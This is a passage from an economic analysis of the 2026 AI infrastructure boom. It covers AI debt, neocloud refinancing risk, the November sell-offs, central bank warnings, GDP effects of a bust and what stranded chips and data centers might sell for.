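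All of these studies measure credit across a whole economy. American private debt fell relative to GDP during the first years of the AI boom, so those years probably would not count as a credit boom by the studies' measures. Most of the studies also rely on data about bank loans, while AI companies have borrowed largely through bonds and private funds. The results are therefore a better guide to what would happen if AI borrowing spread through the banking system than to the danger from the borrowing so far.

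### Are bubbles good for society?

Some economists think investment bubbles are useful even when investors lose money. Carlota Perez argued in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) that speculators pay for the infrastructure for a new technology, and that the rest of the economy learns to use it after the crash. Smith describes the companies that overbuilt railroads and telecom networks as early rather than wrong.

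The best argument for this view is that investors receive only part of the benefit from infrastructure. Before the railways, the price of coal in Britain could double within a dozen miles of the mine. Cheaper transport helped every household and factory that used coal, but railway shareholders collected only the fares and freight charges. If investors normally build too little for this reason, a mania might push them closer to the right amount.

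But the extra money in a mania doesn't go to the right places. In the 1830s the *Edinburgh Review* complained that two, three or four companies were often planning rival lines between the same towns (Harford, 2025, *Are bubbles good, actually?*). The economic historian Mark Casson later designed an efficient British rail network and estimated that 13,000 miles of track could have done the work of the 20,000 that companies built. Demand never justified the other 7,000 miles, because a better-planned network would not have needed them.

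Harford also cites Odlyzko on a third British railway mania, in the 1860s, which was a disaster for investors. Odlyzko considers it debatable whether society gained more than investors lost.

A bust can also delay worthwhile investment. Parliament approved only 8 miles of new railway in 1850, and American telecom companies cut their spending sharply after 2000. Some of the construction that a bubble appears to add would therefore have happened a few years later anyway, perhaps with better technology.

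The labor and materials also had other uses. Suppose $100 invested elsewhere would earn society 6 percent a year. An asset that costs $100 is then worthwhile only if its benefits to everyone, including customers, are worth at least $100 today when discounted at that rate. The table compares two assets that would each be worth $167 if people used them from the start. One, like a railway embankment, provides $10 of benefits a year indefinitely. The other, like a chip, provides about $34 a year but is obsolete after six years, whether or not anyone has used it.

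| Years before anyone uses it | Value today of the long-lived asset | Value today of the six-year asset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $167 | $167 |
| 2 | $148 | $105 |
| 3 | $140 | $76 |
| 5 | $125 | $24 |
| 10 | $93 | $0 |

The long-lived asset can sit idle for almost nine years and still be a good use of the money, while the six-year asset can sit idle for only a little over two. By this standard, the telecom boom may have been a good use of money, since some of the fiber was useful at once and the rest cost little to keep until it was needed. Railway lines that only duplicated others would not meet the standard, however long they lasted.

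### Chips can't wait for customers

Only about a third of the money spent on an AI campus goes to buildings and power equipment that could outlast a long slump, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's figures.

Old fiber also became more useful over time, because companies could send more data through it by attaching new equipment to each end, whereas a chip's hardware can't be upgraded after manufacture.

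AI chips resemble shale wells more than railways or fiber in that both earn much of their money early, and their owners have to keep investing to maintain output. The lasting benefit may be knowledge, such as better training methods, just as shale producers kept their cheaper drilling techniques.

On the other hand, AI companies today are much less likely to have idle equipment than telecom companies were. Cloud companies are renting out nearly all the chips they can install, whereas carriers in 2002 were using a small fraction of their fiber. A shortage of customers would hurt AI investors more than it hurt telecom investors, but there isn't one yet.

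A surplus is also easier to clear when the assets are short-lived. Britain's extra railway lines competed for passengers for decades. When shale producers stopped most of their drilling in 2015, American oil output began falling within months, and prices began to recover the next year. If AI companies stopped buying chips, most of any current surplus would be obsolete by the early 2030s.

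## What could start a bust, and how far would the losses spread?

A bust could begin while customers are still renting every chip the cloud companies install, if lenders start to doubt that the next data center will be profitable. Companies supplying the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion of stock market value between June and mid-November 2026, according to Schmedders. The hyperscalers still spent a record amount in the third quarter.

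### What could go wrong

Current share prices depend on very fast profit growth. In a letter to two members of the European Parliament, Lagarde (2026), president of the European Central Bank, noted that analysts expect profits per share at large American technology companies to grow by about 45 percent a year for three to five years. At that pace, profits would triple in three years. At 25 percent a year, they would almost double but still be 36 percent below the forecast. Investors could therefore lose a lot of money even if profits kept growing quickly.

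Lagarde lists a cheaper open-source model as one possible cause of disappointing revenue. In July, a Chinese lab released a free model that came close to the leading American ones, according to Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* Cloud companies can rent chips to people who run free models, so AI labs would suffer first. But if a lab could no longer charge enough to pay its computing bill, its cloud provider would lose one of its largest customers. Cheaper chips would first hurt the owners of older chips.

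Refinancing could also become too expensive for neoclouds like CoreWeave, whose debts and 15-year building leases can outlast its customers' contracts. Suppose a neocloud in that position has these yearly figures:

| | Years 1–4 | Years 5–6, if the customer renews at 30% less |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's payments | $500 million | $350 million |
| Building rent and running costs | $150 million | $150 million |
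| Payments on a six-year chip loan | $300 million | $300 million |
| Profit or loss | $50 million profit | $100 million loss |

The neocloud would need a new loan to cover the loss, just when its chips were old and its customer was paying less. Even after repaying the first loan, it would owe rent on the building for another nine years.

CoreWeave has $72 billion of liabilities and operates 51 data centers, according to a New York Times report cited by Parekh. Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity is worth $6.3 billion, less than a tenth of those liabilities. In October, bond prices implied a more than 60 percent chance that CoreWeave would miss its obligations.

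A rough calculation gives a similar number. One CoreWeave bond yielded 15 percent, about 10 points more than government debt. If bondholders expected to lose 60 percent of their money in a default, a default risk of about 17 percent a year would explain the gap (10 / 0.6). That implies about a 60 percent chance of default over five years. The true risk is probably lower, because investors also want extra yield for holding such a volatile bond. CoreWeave's chief executive called the market's moves irrational.

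A developer can also lose its tenant if a project is delayed. Parekh cites a report that Microsoft withdrew as the main tenant of a planned data center near London because the grid was not expected to power it until the 2030s. The developer, Nscale, says its relationship with Microsoft is unchanged. Nscale also has a $45 billion deal with Anthropic, which can end the deal if a project in West Virginia falls too far behind schedule. Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85 percent of Nscale's contracts.

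Delays are expensive even if the tenant stays. The buildings and power equipment of the 200 MW campus cost $2.6 billion. If the developer borrowed three-quarters of that at 7.75 percent, each year of delay would add about $150 million in interest before the developer collected any rent.

### Voters against data centers

At least 47 large American data center projects were delayed, withdrawn or refused in 2026, and more than 1,000 communities tried to restrict AI infrastructure, according to Financial Times reporting that Parekh summarizes. The research firm Bernstein considered only about 35 percent of planned American capacity credible.

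The opposition then became national. In the November 3 midterms, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters backed candidates and ballot measures seeking to limit data centers, according to *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026). Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said the next day that building in the United States would be harder and that every hyperscaler was considering other countries.

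UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put about 30 percent of the American capacity expected in 2028 at risk. Dan Ives, a usually bullish technology analyst, expected at least 10 percent of the 800 to 1,000 planned AI data centers to disappear. He still forecast capital spending of more than $1 trillion in 2027, but thought its growth would peak that year instead of in 2028 or 2029.

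These limits hurt some companies much more than others. If developers build fewer data centers, chipmakers sell less, but companies that already own data centers face less competition and can charge higher rents. On November 5, Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 9 percent and AMD's by 15 percent, while Amazon's and Alphabet's fell only 2 to 2.5 percent, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). CoreWeave also owns scarce capacity, but its shares fell 12 percent, probably because it needs to keep borrowing to finish the capacity it has promised.

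### From a weak bond market to the November sell-offs

Credit tightened before share prices fell sharply. Global sales of AI debt dropped from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh. That comparison exaggerates the trend because June was unusually busy. The roughly $35 billion deal for Anthropic's chips, if included, made up almost a third of June's total. The Federal Reserve's count of $680 billion by October averages about $68 billion a month. September was still very weak, at about a third of that average, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same debt.

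Lenders were most cautious about companies with large plans and little income. SB Energy, majority-owned by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, has not completed any data centers. It needs $174 billion to deliver on contracts worth $430 billion, mostly with OpenAI, and has put its stock market listing on hold. The neocloud Nebius had raised perhaps 20 percent of the $250 billion it needs. Investors were also worried about the $18 billion of debt financing a data center campus in New Mexico that Oracle is building for OpenAI.

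In April, PIMCO's funds put $10 billion into debt for another Oracle data center, in addition to their Hyperion bonds. Schmedders reports that by late October they had sold about half of both holdings at a profit.

The Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, reached a record high on October 6. It was down more than 5 percent during the day on November 5. By then, CoreWeave's shares had lost at least half their value in a month, and the cost of insuring its debt against default had reached a record high.

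A larger fall came in the week of November 16, when the Nasdaq dropped 10 percent in its worst week since 2020. Its companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value, according to *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026). Nvidia's shares fell 23 percent that week, although its quarterly revenue had more than doubled to $115.8 billion.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a cloud company under investigation for possible export control violations. The board reinstated him on November 23, and Nvidia's shares jumped 30 percent that day (Deutscher, 2026, *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*). AI shares slipped again two days later but rallied at the end of the month.

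### How much of this was about AI?

The votes against data centers, a cause specific to AI, led to the fall on November 5. Interest rates don't explain the fall well, because the ten-year Treasury yield had just slipped to 4.84 percent.

The causes of the mid-November fall are harder to separate. Nvidia has about 24 billion shares, so a 23 percent drop from around $170 cost its shareholders a little under $1 trillion. The Nvidia scandal can therefore directly explain at most a quarter of the Nasdaq's loss, although it may also have frightened investors in other chip companies.

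Higher rates probably mattered as well. The ten-year yield rose by 0.28 percentage points between early November and November 16. In the earlier example of a share with 6 percent growth, raising the required return from 10 to 10.28 percent lowers the price by about 6.5 percent. But yields peaked on the first day of the sell-off and then dipped, so they don't explain why shares kept falling.

Anthropic also went public that week and raised more than $93 billion. Some investors may have sold other technology shares to buy into it.

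Demand showed no sign of collapsing. Nvidia's sales were strong, and the memory chip maker Micron said it had already sold 75 percent of what it could make in 2027. Investors seem to have been reconsidering how much future growth was worth, and which companies could afford to wait for it.

So far, this has been a severe correction and a credit squeeze for weaker borrowers. A bust would also require a sustained fall in AI investment, with defaults or forced sales. Capital spending was still rising, and PIMCO sold its bonds by choice. Anthropic raised its $93 billion in the worst week for technology shares in six years. Its shares fell below their offer price within days, but by December 4 they were about 45 percent above it, according to Fortune.

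The squeeze was also narrow. By late October, the yield gap between highly rated corporate bonds and government debt had barely changed, and the gap for riskier bonds had widened only slightly, according to 樊. The first clear signs of a bust would be a hyperscaler cutting its plans for 2027 and a large neocloud failing to refinance its debt.

### What happens if one hyperscaler spends $50 billion less?

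Suppose a hyperscaler cuts its planned capex by $50 billion but keeps paying all its existing bills. If the cut is divided in the same proportions as the cost of the 200 MW campus, makers of computing equipment lose $34 billion of sales, builders lose $13.5 billion and suppliers of power equipment lose $2.5 billion.

Nvidia is selling chips at a rate of about $463 billion a year, so it could absorb a spending cut by one customer. If all five hyperscalers made the same cut, equipment makers would lose $170 billion, equal to 37 percent of Nvidia's sales. Nvidia would then have less money to invest in neoclouds or guarantee their loans. According to Croucher, it already says it will be "disciplined and selective" about such support.

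A landlord with a signed lease would still collect rent. But a developer that had bought land and ordered transformers before it had a tenant might not find one, and without a lease to show lenders, it might have to sell the site or default.

SPVs like Hyperion's would also keep collecting rent, but investors might worry about whether the hyperscaler would renew its leases. If investors demanded a 7.5 percent yield on a 20-year bond that pays 6.5 percent, its price would fall by about 10 percent, even though the SPV had not missed a payment. The bonds for the same tenant's other campuses would probably fall too.

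The funds that own those bonds would have to report the loss. If investors wanted their money back, a mutual fund would have to sell assets, possibly bonds unrelated to AI that were easier to sell. Many private credit funds can limit withdrawals instead. Some were already doing so in the fall of 2026, 樊 reports. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that the lack of information about who holds AI debt could make a sell-off worse, according to Lichtenberg.

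Life insurers and pension funds can usually wait for a bond to mature, so they may never take the 10 percent loss. But if a rating agency downgrades the bond, an insurer may have to hold more capital against it, which leaves less to lend to the next project.

Banks that lend to private credit funds lose money only after the funds' investors have lost all of theirs. Suppose a fund makes $100 million of loans using $60 million from investors and $40 million from a bank. If the loans lose 20 percent of their value, the investors lose a third of their money and the bank loses nothing. The bank would lose money only if the loans fell by more than 60 percent. It could still spread the damage by demanding early repayment, since the fund would then have to sell loans at a bad time.

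The hyperscaler in this example never missed a payment. Schmedders likewise argues that when one customer cuts its plans, several investments can lose value at once and lenders can become less willing to finance anyone else.

### What the central banks are worried about

The Federal Reserve, the ECB and the Bank of England all published warnings in November 2026. They measured slightly different things.

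| Central bank | Companies | What it counted | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle | Leases not yet begun, guarantees and contracts | Over $3 trillion, in addition to $800 billion of debt |
| ECB | The same seven and Anthropic | All commitments off the balance sheet | Over $4 trillion |
| Bank of England | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX | Debt as well as commitments off the balance sheet | Just over $4 trillion |

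None of these figures is a forecast of losses, since they include ordinary purchases.

The ECB made the most detailed comparison with 2008. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, describes five similarities:

- Companies have obligations that work like debt but do not appear as debt in their accounts.
- Some revenue comes from customers that the seller itself has funded.
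- Bond investors may not believe the credit ratings.
- Some loans last longer than the equipment they paid for.
- Debt is building up outside the banks.

The ECB expects that if AI profits disappoint, the hidden debt will gradually appear on the companies' balance sheets and their credit ratings will fall. Lichtenberg compares this to December 2007, when Citigroup took $49 billion of assets it had kept in separate vehicles back onto its balance sheet. The comparison is useful but limited, because Citigroup's vehicles had to keep renewing short-term loans and their lenders could leave within months, while Hyperion's bondholders have lent until 2049 and cannot ask for their money back early.

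The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) concludes that a fall in AI asset prices would do little direct damage to euro area banks but could hurt them through their links to funds and other lenders. Lagarde expects losses to reach Europe mainly through falling share prices, because European investors hold little AI debt so far.

In May the ECB simulated a severe global shock to private credit. Direct losses in the euro area were limited, but insurers and pension funds faced larger losses when the prices of shares, risky bonds and loans to indebted companies also fell, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*.

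The Bank of England expects the hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of all bonds from highly rated companies (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). It described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" (Faisal, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, 2026). It worries most that trouble in one market could spread more easily to others.

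The New York Fed surveyed 23 market contacts in September and October, and 87 percent named AI as a leading risk to the financial system, up from half in the spring. The Federal Reserve still describes the banking system as sound and resilient, according to EconoTimes.

### A stress test of AI debt

Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, has estimated how large the losses on AI debt might be. He first added up the debt in each part of the market.

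| Type of debt | Amount |
|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' own bonds | $520 billion |
| Loans for data centers and other projects | About $250 billion |
| Private credit | About $200 billion (Hepp's estimate) |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | About $60 billion |
| Loans secured by chips and other computing assets | About $35 billion |
| Total | About $1,065 billion |

He then assumed that investors suddenly became much more worried about AI debt and that AI-related shares lost $10–14 trillion. In that case, lenders would permanently lose $60–140 billion, or 6 to 13 percent of the total. Most of the fall in share prices would not cause loan losses, because a company can lose half its market value and still pay its debts.

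If the hyperscalers repaid all their own bonds, lenders would lose between 11 and 26 percent of the other $545 billion of debt. Private credit funds and specialized AI infrastructure funds would take the first losses, which would pass to the pension plans and university endowments that invest in them. Insurers owned by private equity firms would also lose money, as would shareholders in business development companies, which are funds that lend to businesses. Banks would lose less because borrowers usually have to repay them first.

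Hepp expects these losses to emerge slowly, because most of the lenders don't depend on short-term loans and private funds revalue their holdings only from time to time. There might be failed refinancings and delayed projects over several years instead of a panic in one week. That would be less dangerous than the 2008 crisis, but pension trustees could take longer to find out what they had lost.

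The estimate is sensible as an order of magnitude. Its weakest part is the assumed $10–14 trillion fall in share values, which Hepp chose as an illustration, not a forecast. The test also leaves out about $675 billion of leases that have not yet begun, and it could not reliably measure suppliers' guarantees. These guarantees could fail when lenders need them most. If several labs stopped paying for their chips, for example, Broadcom would have to compensate lenders just as its own sales were collapsing.

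The debt is also growing quickly. If it doubled with the same mix and loss rates, lenders would lose $120–280 billion.

### How much would GDP fall?

A bust would reduce GDP directly because companies would build less, and indirectly because shareholders would feel poorer and spend less. *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, estimated the indirect effect using 2025 data. American households owned about $40 trillion of shares. If the price of shares relative to profits fell by a quarter, to slightly above its long-run average, households would lose about $10 trillion. People usually cut their spending by about 2 cents for each dollar of stock market losses, so consumer spending would fall by $200 billion, or 0.65 percent of GDP.

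The table below adds the lost investment. It assumes the hyperscalers start from $800 billion of capex, spend 70 percent of it in the United States and import half of their computing equipment. GDP is $32 trillion.

| | Moderate bust | Severe bust |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in hyperscaler capex | 30% ($240 billion) | 60% ($480 billion) |
| Fall in American production of buildings and equipment | $111 billion | $222 billion |
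| Fall in households' share wealth | $5 trillion | $12 trillion |
| Fall in consumer spending | $100 billion | $240 billion |
| Combined effect | 0.7% of GDP | 1.4% of GDP |

The severe case would wipe out most of a normal year's growth of around 2 percent. It could cause a recession once laid-off builders and engineers also cut their spending. EPI estimated a smaller loss, with the end of the boost from AI shares and investment taking nearly 1 percent off GDP, but that might still push a weak economy into recession.

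The consumer estimate is less certain. If people cut their spending by 4 cents for each dollar they lost, the severe case would cost 2.2 percent of GDP, but households might take several years to adjust.

A bust would also have some benefits. If AI companies borrowed less, interest rates would probably fall, which would help homebuyers and small businesses. Other builders would pay less for electricians and steel. These benefits would take time, since a construction company cannot switch from data centers to houses in a month.

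EPI points out that the losses of 2008 were about twice as large relative to the economy. About half of them were in housing, where each dollar lost cuts spending two or three times as much as a dollar lost in shares. EPI also saw little dangerous debt in the AI boom, but its data predated most of the borrowing.

### Would the government rescue anyone?

The Federal Reserve would probably respond first by cutting interest rates. It has room to cut rates by almost 4 percentage points, but inflation was above 4 percent in May 2026, and officials might hesitate if it was still high when the bust came. They would have more freedom to cut if falling demand for chips, power equipment and labor brought prices down.

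The Federal Reserve could also lend to healthy companies that suddenly could not borrow, as it did in 2008 by buying short-term corporate debt. EPI supports such lending because it helps markets as a whole without saving particular firms. It also wants Congress to raise unemployment benefits, food assistance and the child tax credit in a recession. These increases would support spending directly, but the government would have to borrow more when it already pays about 5 percent on ten-year debt.

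Rescuing an AI company would be much harder to justify, because a bankruptcy court can keep a company operating while its owners and lenders take losses, as happened with many telecom networks. The best argument for a rescue is that a sudden shutdown would hurt any hospitals, businesses and government agencies that depend on the lab or cloud provider. But the government could lend enough to keep services running during the bankruptcy and insist on being repaid first.

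A broader rescue would mostly help investors who had already been paid extra for taking the risk. Someone who bought a CoreWeave bond at a yield of 15 percent was earning 10 percentage points a year more than on government debt. If taxpayers covered the loss, the investor would keep that extra return without having borne the risk, and lenders would be less careful in the next boom. People can accept this Austrian objection without accepting the rest of the theory.

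Politics also makes a rescue of AI companies unlikely. The White House AI czar ruled one out in November 2025, and a year later voters elected a Congress that is more hostile to data centers. Help for insurers or pension funds would be easier to defend, because their customers never chose to invest in AI. Officials could present it as protection for retirees, even if much of the money supported the price of data center debt.

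Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh said in November that the Board's staff had begun modeling several scenarios for AI, including one in which it falls short of expectations. The Federal Reserve stress-tests large banks every year, but those tests do not cover the funds and insurers that hold most of the riskiest AI debt.

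## Which assets would be sold, reused or abandoned?

When a data center's owner goes bankrupt, the buildings and chips usually still work. A new owner who buys them cheaply can make money at rents that ruined the old one, as the buyers of failed telecom networks did. What happens to each asset depends mainly on three tests:

- **Does its income cover its running costs?** If it does, someone will probably keep using it, because nobody can recover the cost of building it by turning it off.
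- **Can someone else use it?** If only AI companies can, its price depends on whether they have money to spend.
- **How fast does it age?** A substation can stand unused for several years and lose little value, but an idle AI chip loses much of its value every year.

A stranded asset is one that cannot cover its running costs in any available use.

### At what rent would a chip stop running?

Turning a chip off saves its owner money only when the chip's rent falls below its running costs, mainly electricity, repairs and staff. On the 200 MW campus, each chip uses about 2.4 kilowatts, including cooling. Running costs other than electricity come to about $160 million a year, or 22 cents per chip per hour.

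The table uses these figures for Nvidia's B200, a recent chip. It assumes that an H100, from 2022, needs the same upkeep but only 1.5 kilowatts. The H100 rent is the mid-October transaction price from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The B200 rent is an implied price for late November from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

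| Per chip per hour | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.12 | $0.19 |
| Repairs, staff and other upkeep | $0.22 | $0.22 |
| Rent at which the owner would turn it off | $0.34 | $0.41 |
| Current rent | $2.74 | $9.52 |
| Fall in rent needed to reach that point | 88% | 96% |

The upkeep figure is a rough guess, but even if it were three times as high, owners would keep the B200 running until its rent had fallen by 91 percent.

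The same calculation applies after a bankruptcy. Suppose B200 rents fell to $2 an hour and then dropped by 30 percent a year. A buyer who expected three more years of use and wanted a 15 percent return could pay about $22,000 for a chip that originally cost $67,000, including its share of the servers and networking. The first owner and its lenders would lose two-thirds of their money, but the chip would keep running.

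Rents could still fall close to the shutdown level if there were many more chips than customers, because owners would rather accept any rent above running costs than earn nothing. They would turn off H100s first, because a B200 rents for 3.5 times as much as an H100 but costs only about a fifth more to run. If both rents fell by the same percentage, owners would start turning off H100s when a B200 still earned $1.18 an hour.

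A bust could also keep some old chips running longer. At current rents, an owner with no spare electricity might do better to scrap a working H100 and use its power for a new B200. After running costs, the H100 earns about $1.60 an hour for each kilowatt it uses, while the B200 would earn about $3, even after repaying its purchase price over five years. If all rents fell by 75 percent, the H100 would earn 23 cents and the new B200 only 5 cents, so the owner would keep the H100.

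A legal dispute is the more likely interruption, since the chips and the building often belong to different companies with different lenders. In the Anthropic deal, one SPV owns the racks and other companies own the buildings. If Anthropic stopped paying, these owners would have good reason to settle quickly, because the racks would be useless without power and the buildings would earn nothing without racks. Epoch AI notes that at the Lake Mariner site, Google can pay any rent that Fluidstack misses and take over its lease.

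### Why forced sales bring low prices

The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained in *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (1992) why equipment can sell for much less than it is worth. The company that could make the best use of it is usually in the same industry as the seller. If the whole industry is in trouble, that company is also short of cash, and an outsider with less use for the equipment buys it instead.

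For example, a rack on the 200 MW campus cost about $4.8 million. Suppose two rival cloud companies could each earn enough from it to pay $2.5 million, while a university could justify paying only $1 million. If both companies can bid, the price will be close to $2.5 million. If neither can borrow the money to bid, the university gets the rack for $1 million or less.

The seller's loss is not always a loss to society. If the university used the rack as productively as a cloud company would, the low price would only transfer wealth from the seller's lenders to the university. Society loses when the rack is put to a less valuable use.

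In *Displaced Capital*, Ramey and Shapiro (2001) measured such losses at three aerospace plants in southern California that closed or wound down after the Cold War. They obtained records of more than 20,000 lots, which sold for $18.7 million in total. They knew the original purchase price of 127 of the more expensive items, so they could adjust it for inflation and age to calculate what the equipment should have been worth.

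The aerospace equipment sold for an average of 28 cents on the dollar. Forklifts, which almost any factory can use, lost about 42 percent of their value for reasons other than age. Profilers, machines at least 75 feet long that cut large pieces of wings and fuselages, lost 84 percent. Buyers from other industries pay little for features they don't need. One company bought a wind tunnel that could reach 270 miles per hour and rented it to bicycle helmet designers, most of whom needed only low speeds.

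Aerospace companies paid about 40 percent more than outsiders for comparable equipment, but sellers needed time to find them. The owner of one plant had plenty of cash and spent four months negotiating private sales before holding an auction. Other aerospace companies bought 32 percent of its equipment by value. The owner of another plant was deeply in debt and went straight to auction, where other aerospace companies bought less than 5 percent.

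An indebted neocloud would be under the same pressure to sell quickly, and its chips would lose value faster while it waited. Four months is about 7 percent of a chip's five-year life, whereas the aerospace equipment lost only about 5 percent of its value in a whole year.

Aerospace does not appear to be an unusually bad case. An auction expert told Ramey and Shapiro that its equipment was among the easiest to sell to other industries, rating it 10 out of 10, compared with 2 for steel. Used airliners, by contrast, lost almost nothing beyond normal depreciation when sold during a period of growth in air travel. AI chips may hold their value similarly well while demand is growing, but lenders need to know what the chips would sell for in a slump.

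### What bankrupt companies' equipment is worth

Kermani and Ma's *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms* covers a much wider range of industries. American companies that reorganize in bankruptcy have to estimate what their assets would bring if they closed and sold everything, usually over six months to a year. The paper uses about 400 of these estimates from cases filed between 2000 and 2018.

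| Industry | Resale value of plant and equipment, as a share of book value |
|---|---|
| Transportation services | 62% |
| Electricity and gas | 50% |
| Average industry | 35% |
| Business services, which include data processing | 31% |
| Communications | 24% |

Most of the estimates come from professional appraisers rather than sales, but they were close to auction results where Kermani and Ma could compare the two. Book value already subtracts depreciation, so a company that depreciates its chips too slowly would recover an even smaller share of it.

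Recovery was lower for assets that were hard to move, built to order or quick to wear out. These three traits explained almost 40 percent of the differences in recovery between industries. Chips are easy to move but age quickly, while data center buildings last but cannot be moved. The state of the industry mattered less, as recovery was only 1.5 percentage points higher when industry sales growth was 10 points higher. If that relationship held in a severe AI slump, a 60-point drop in growth would lower recovery from 31 to 22 percent.

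If the racks in the $34.5 billion Anthropic deal sold for 31 percent of that amount, they would bring in about $10.7 billion. If Anthropic defaulted with all the debt outstanding, Broadcom would then have to pay the A1 and A2 lenders another $19.3 billion. The racks would probably sell for much more in today's shortage. But Chicago Booth's Stefan Hepp warns that if several large labs defaulted, many used chips could reach the market at once.

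Kermani and Ma also found that the assets of the typical company in their sample, valued separately, were worth about half as much as the operating business. Lenders would therefore usually do better to sell a working data center with its chips and customers than to remove the racks and sell them.

### Who could buy?

If the neoclouds were the only companies to fail, the hyperscalers would be strong buyers. They have the customers and staff to use whole sites and, in most cases, the credit to buy them. AI labs could buy too, particularly Anthropic after its large share sale. Prices would fall, but probably not as far as in the aerospace study.

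If the hyperscalers' revenue also disappointed, they would have spare capacity of their own. Investment funds and governments might buy sites and wait for demand to recover, but they would want a low price for taking the risk. Chinese companies want advanced chips, but American export controls would block many sales to them.

Scientists, film studios and drug companies also use these chips. CoreWeave sold computing for visual effects before the AI boom, according to Tom's Hardware. But these markets are small compared with AI, and some of Nvidia's newest AI chips are poor at the high-precision arithmetic that many scientific simulations need. The largest alternative use is probably cheaper AI services, such as running free models for customers who can't afford today's rents.

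### What happened to Ethereum's mining chips

The cryptocurrency network Ethereum shows what can happen when graphics chips lose their main use overnight. Until September 15, 2022, it paid "miners" to verify transactions by solving computing puzzles, mostly on graphics cards. It then switched to verifiers who put up their own coins as a deposit. Tom's Hardware's *A Close Look at GPU Prices Right Before the Ethereum Merge* estimated that about 20 million graphics chips had been mining Ethereum.

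*The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) tracked how much of Ethereum's mining power moved to other cryptocurrencies. Each currency uses a different puzzle, so the study used the speeds of 12 popular graphics cards to convert mining power to a common measure. At the peak, at least 41 percent of Ethereum's mining power had moved to other currencies. Five months later, only about 12 percent was still mining them.

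The other currencies were too small to support so many miners. Mining power on the largest of them, Ethereum Classic, rose about sixfold in just over a week. Miners of a currency split a roughly fixed payout, so each machine's share shrank. After five months, the same computing power earned about 88 percent less than it had on Ethereum.

That made most mining unprofitable. Just before the change, most cards were earning less than 50 cents a day, while a 250-watt card uses about 48 cents of electricity a day at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Some miners kept going because they hoped prices would rise, wanted the heat or believed in the currency.

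Graphics card prices fell mostly before Ethereum's move to proof-of-stake, because the change was widely expected. Harper found in *How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market?* that three popular Nvidia cards lost about 60 percent of their value in the year to August 2022. Falling cryptocurrency prices and the end of a chip shortage also contributed. According to TechSpot, two of Nvidia's best cards fell in price by more than 20 percent between August and September, but Nvidia was announcing their replacements at the same time. Merchants in China told Cao of the South China Morning Post that prices were the lowest ever.

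Some miners, including Hut 8 and HIVE, tried to switch to AI by offering their graphics chips for AI and scientific computing, but both companies reported large losses. ChatGPT appeared two months after the change, and demand for AI chips soon soared, but mostly for far more powerful chips than miners had.

An AI slump would be less sudden than the one in crypto mining, since millions of people would still pay for AI. But the used hardware would be harder to sell, because only another data center could power and cool a rack of AI chips, while anyone with a gaming computer could use a miner's secondhand card.

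### How bitcoin mines became AI data centers

Bitcoin miners' machines were even less useful, because their specialized chips can do almost nothing except mine. But the miners had large grid connections, which AI companies badly needed.

Core Scientific, one of the largest American miners, went bankrupt in December 2022 and emerged in January 2024. It then began converting mining sites into data centers for CoreWeave, starting with a contract for 200 MW. Weiss (2025), in *CoreWeave’s $9 billion acquisition of Core Scientific provides an AI road map*, described a deal for CoreWeave to buy all of Core Scientific, but shareholders of Core Scientific later voted the deal down.

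Miners are also behind three of the five projects that will house Anthropic's chips.

| Site | Bitcoin miner | Computing capacity | Project debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion |

Together they have borrowed almost $10 million per megawatt, so most of the buildings and equipment on these sites will be new. The miners mainly contributed land, power and experience in building large electrical projects. Epoch AI points out that a site with a finished grid connection and permits is not interchangeable with an empty field.

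This is good evidence that a grid connection can outlast the business it was built for, but weaker evidence of what the connection would sell for in an AI bust. The miners were lucky that a richer industry wanted their connections. If AI companies stopped building, the next buyer might be a factory, or a bitcoin miner that could pay much less. A utility may also take back capacity that nobody uses.

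### Empty buildings and half-built sites

An empty data center is cheap to keep, since its owner pays mainly for security, insurance and property tax. Leased buildings would probably empty first. Van Nieuwerburgh expects hyperscalers that need less computing to move work from rented sites to ones they own. Residual value guarantees would protect some landlords, but others would have to find new tenants.

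It would be hard to fill an AI building with ordinary servers. The 200 MW campus has space for about 1,170 racks that each draw roughly 143 kilowatts. If the owner replaced each one with an ordinary 10-kilowatt rack, the campus would use only 7 percent of its power capacity. Most of what the builder spent on cooling and electrical equipment would be wasted.

Van Nieuwerburgh warns that new chips could make today's AI data centers obsolete, just as AI racks made many older ones obsolete. Some training campuses are also far from cities, so they are less suitable for services that need very fast responses. The distance matters less for chatbots, whose users would hardly notice a delay of a few hundredths of a second.

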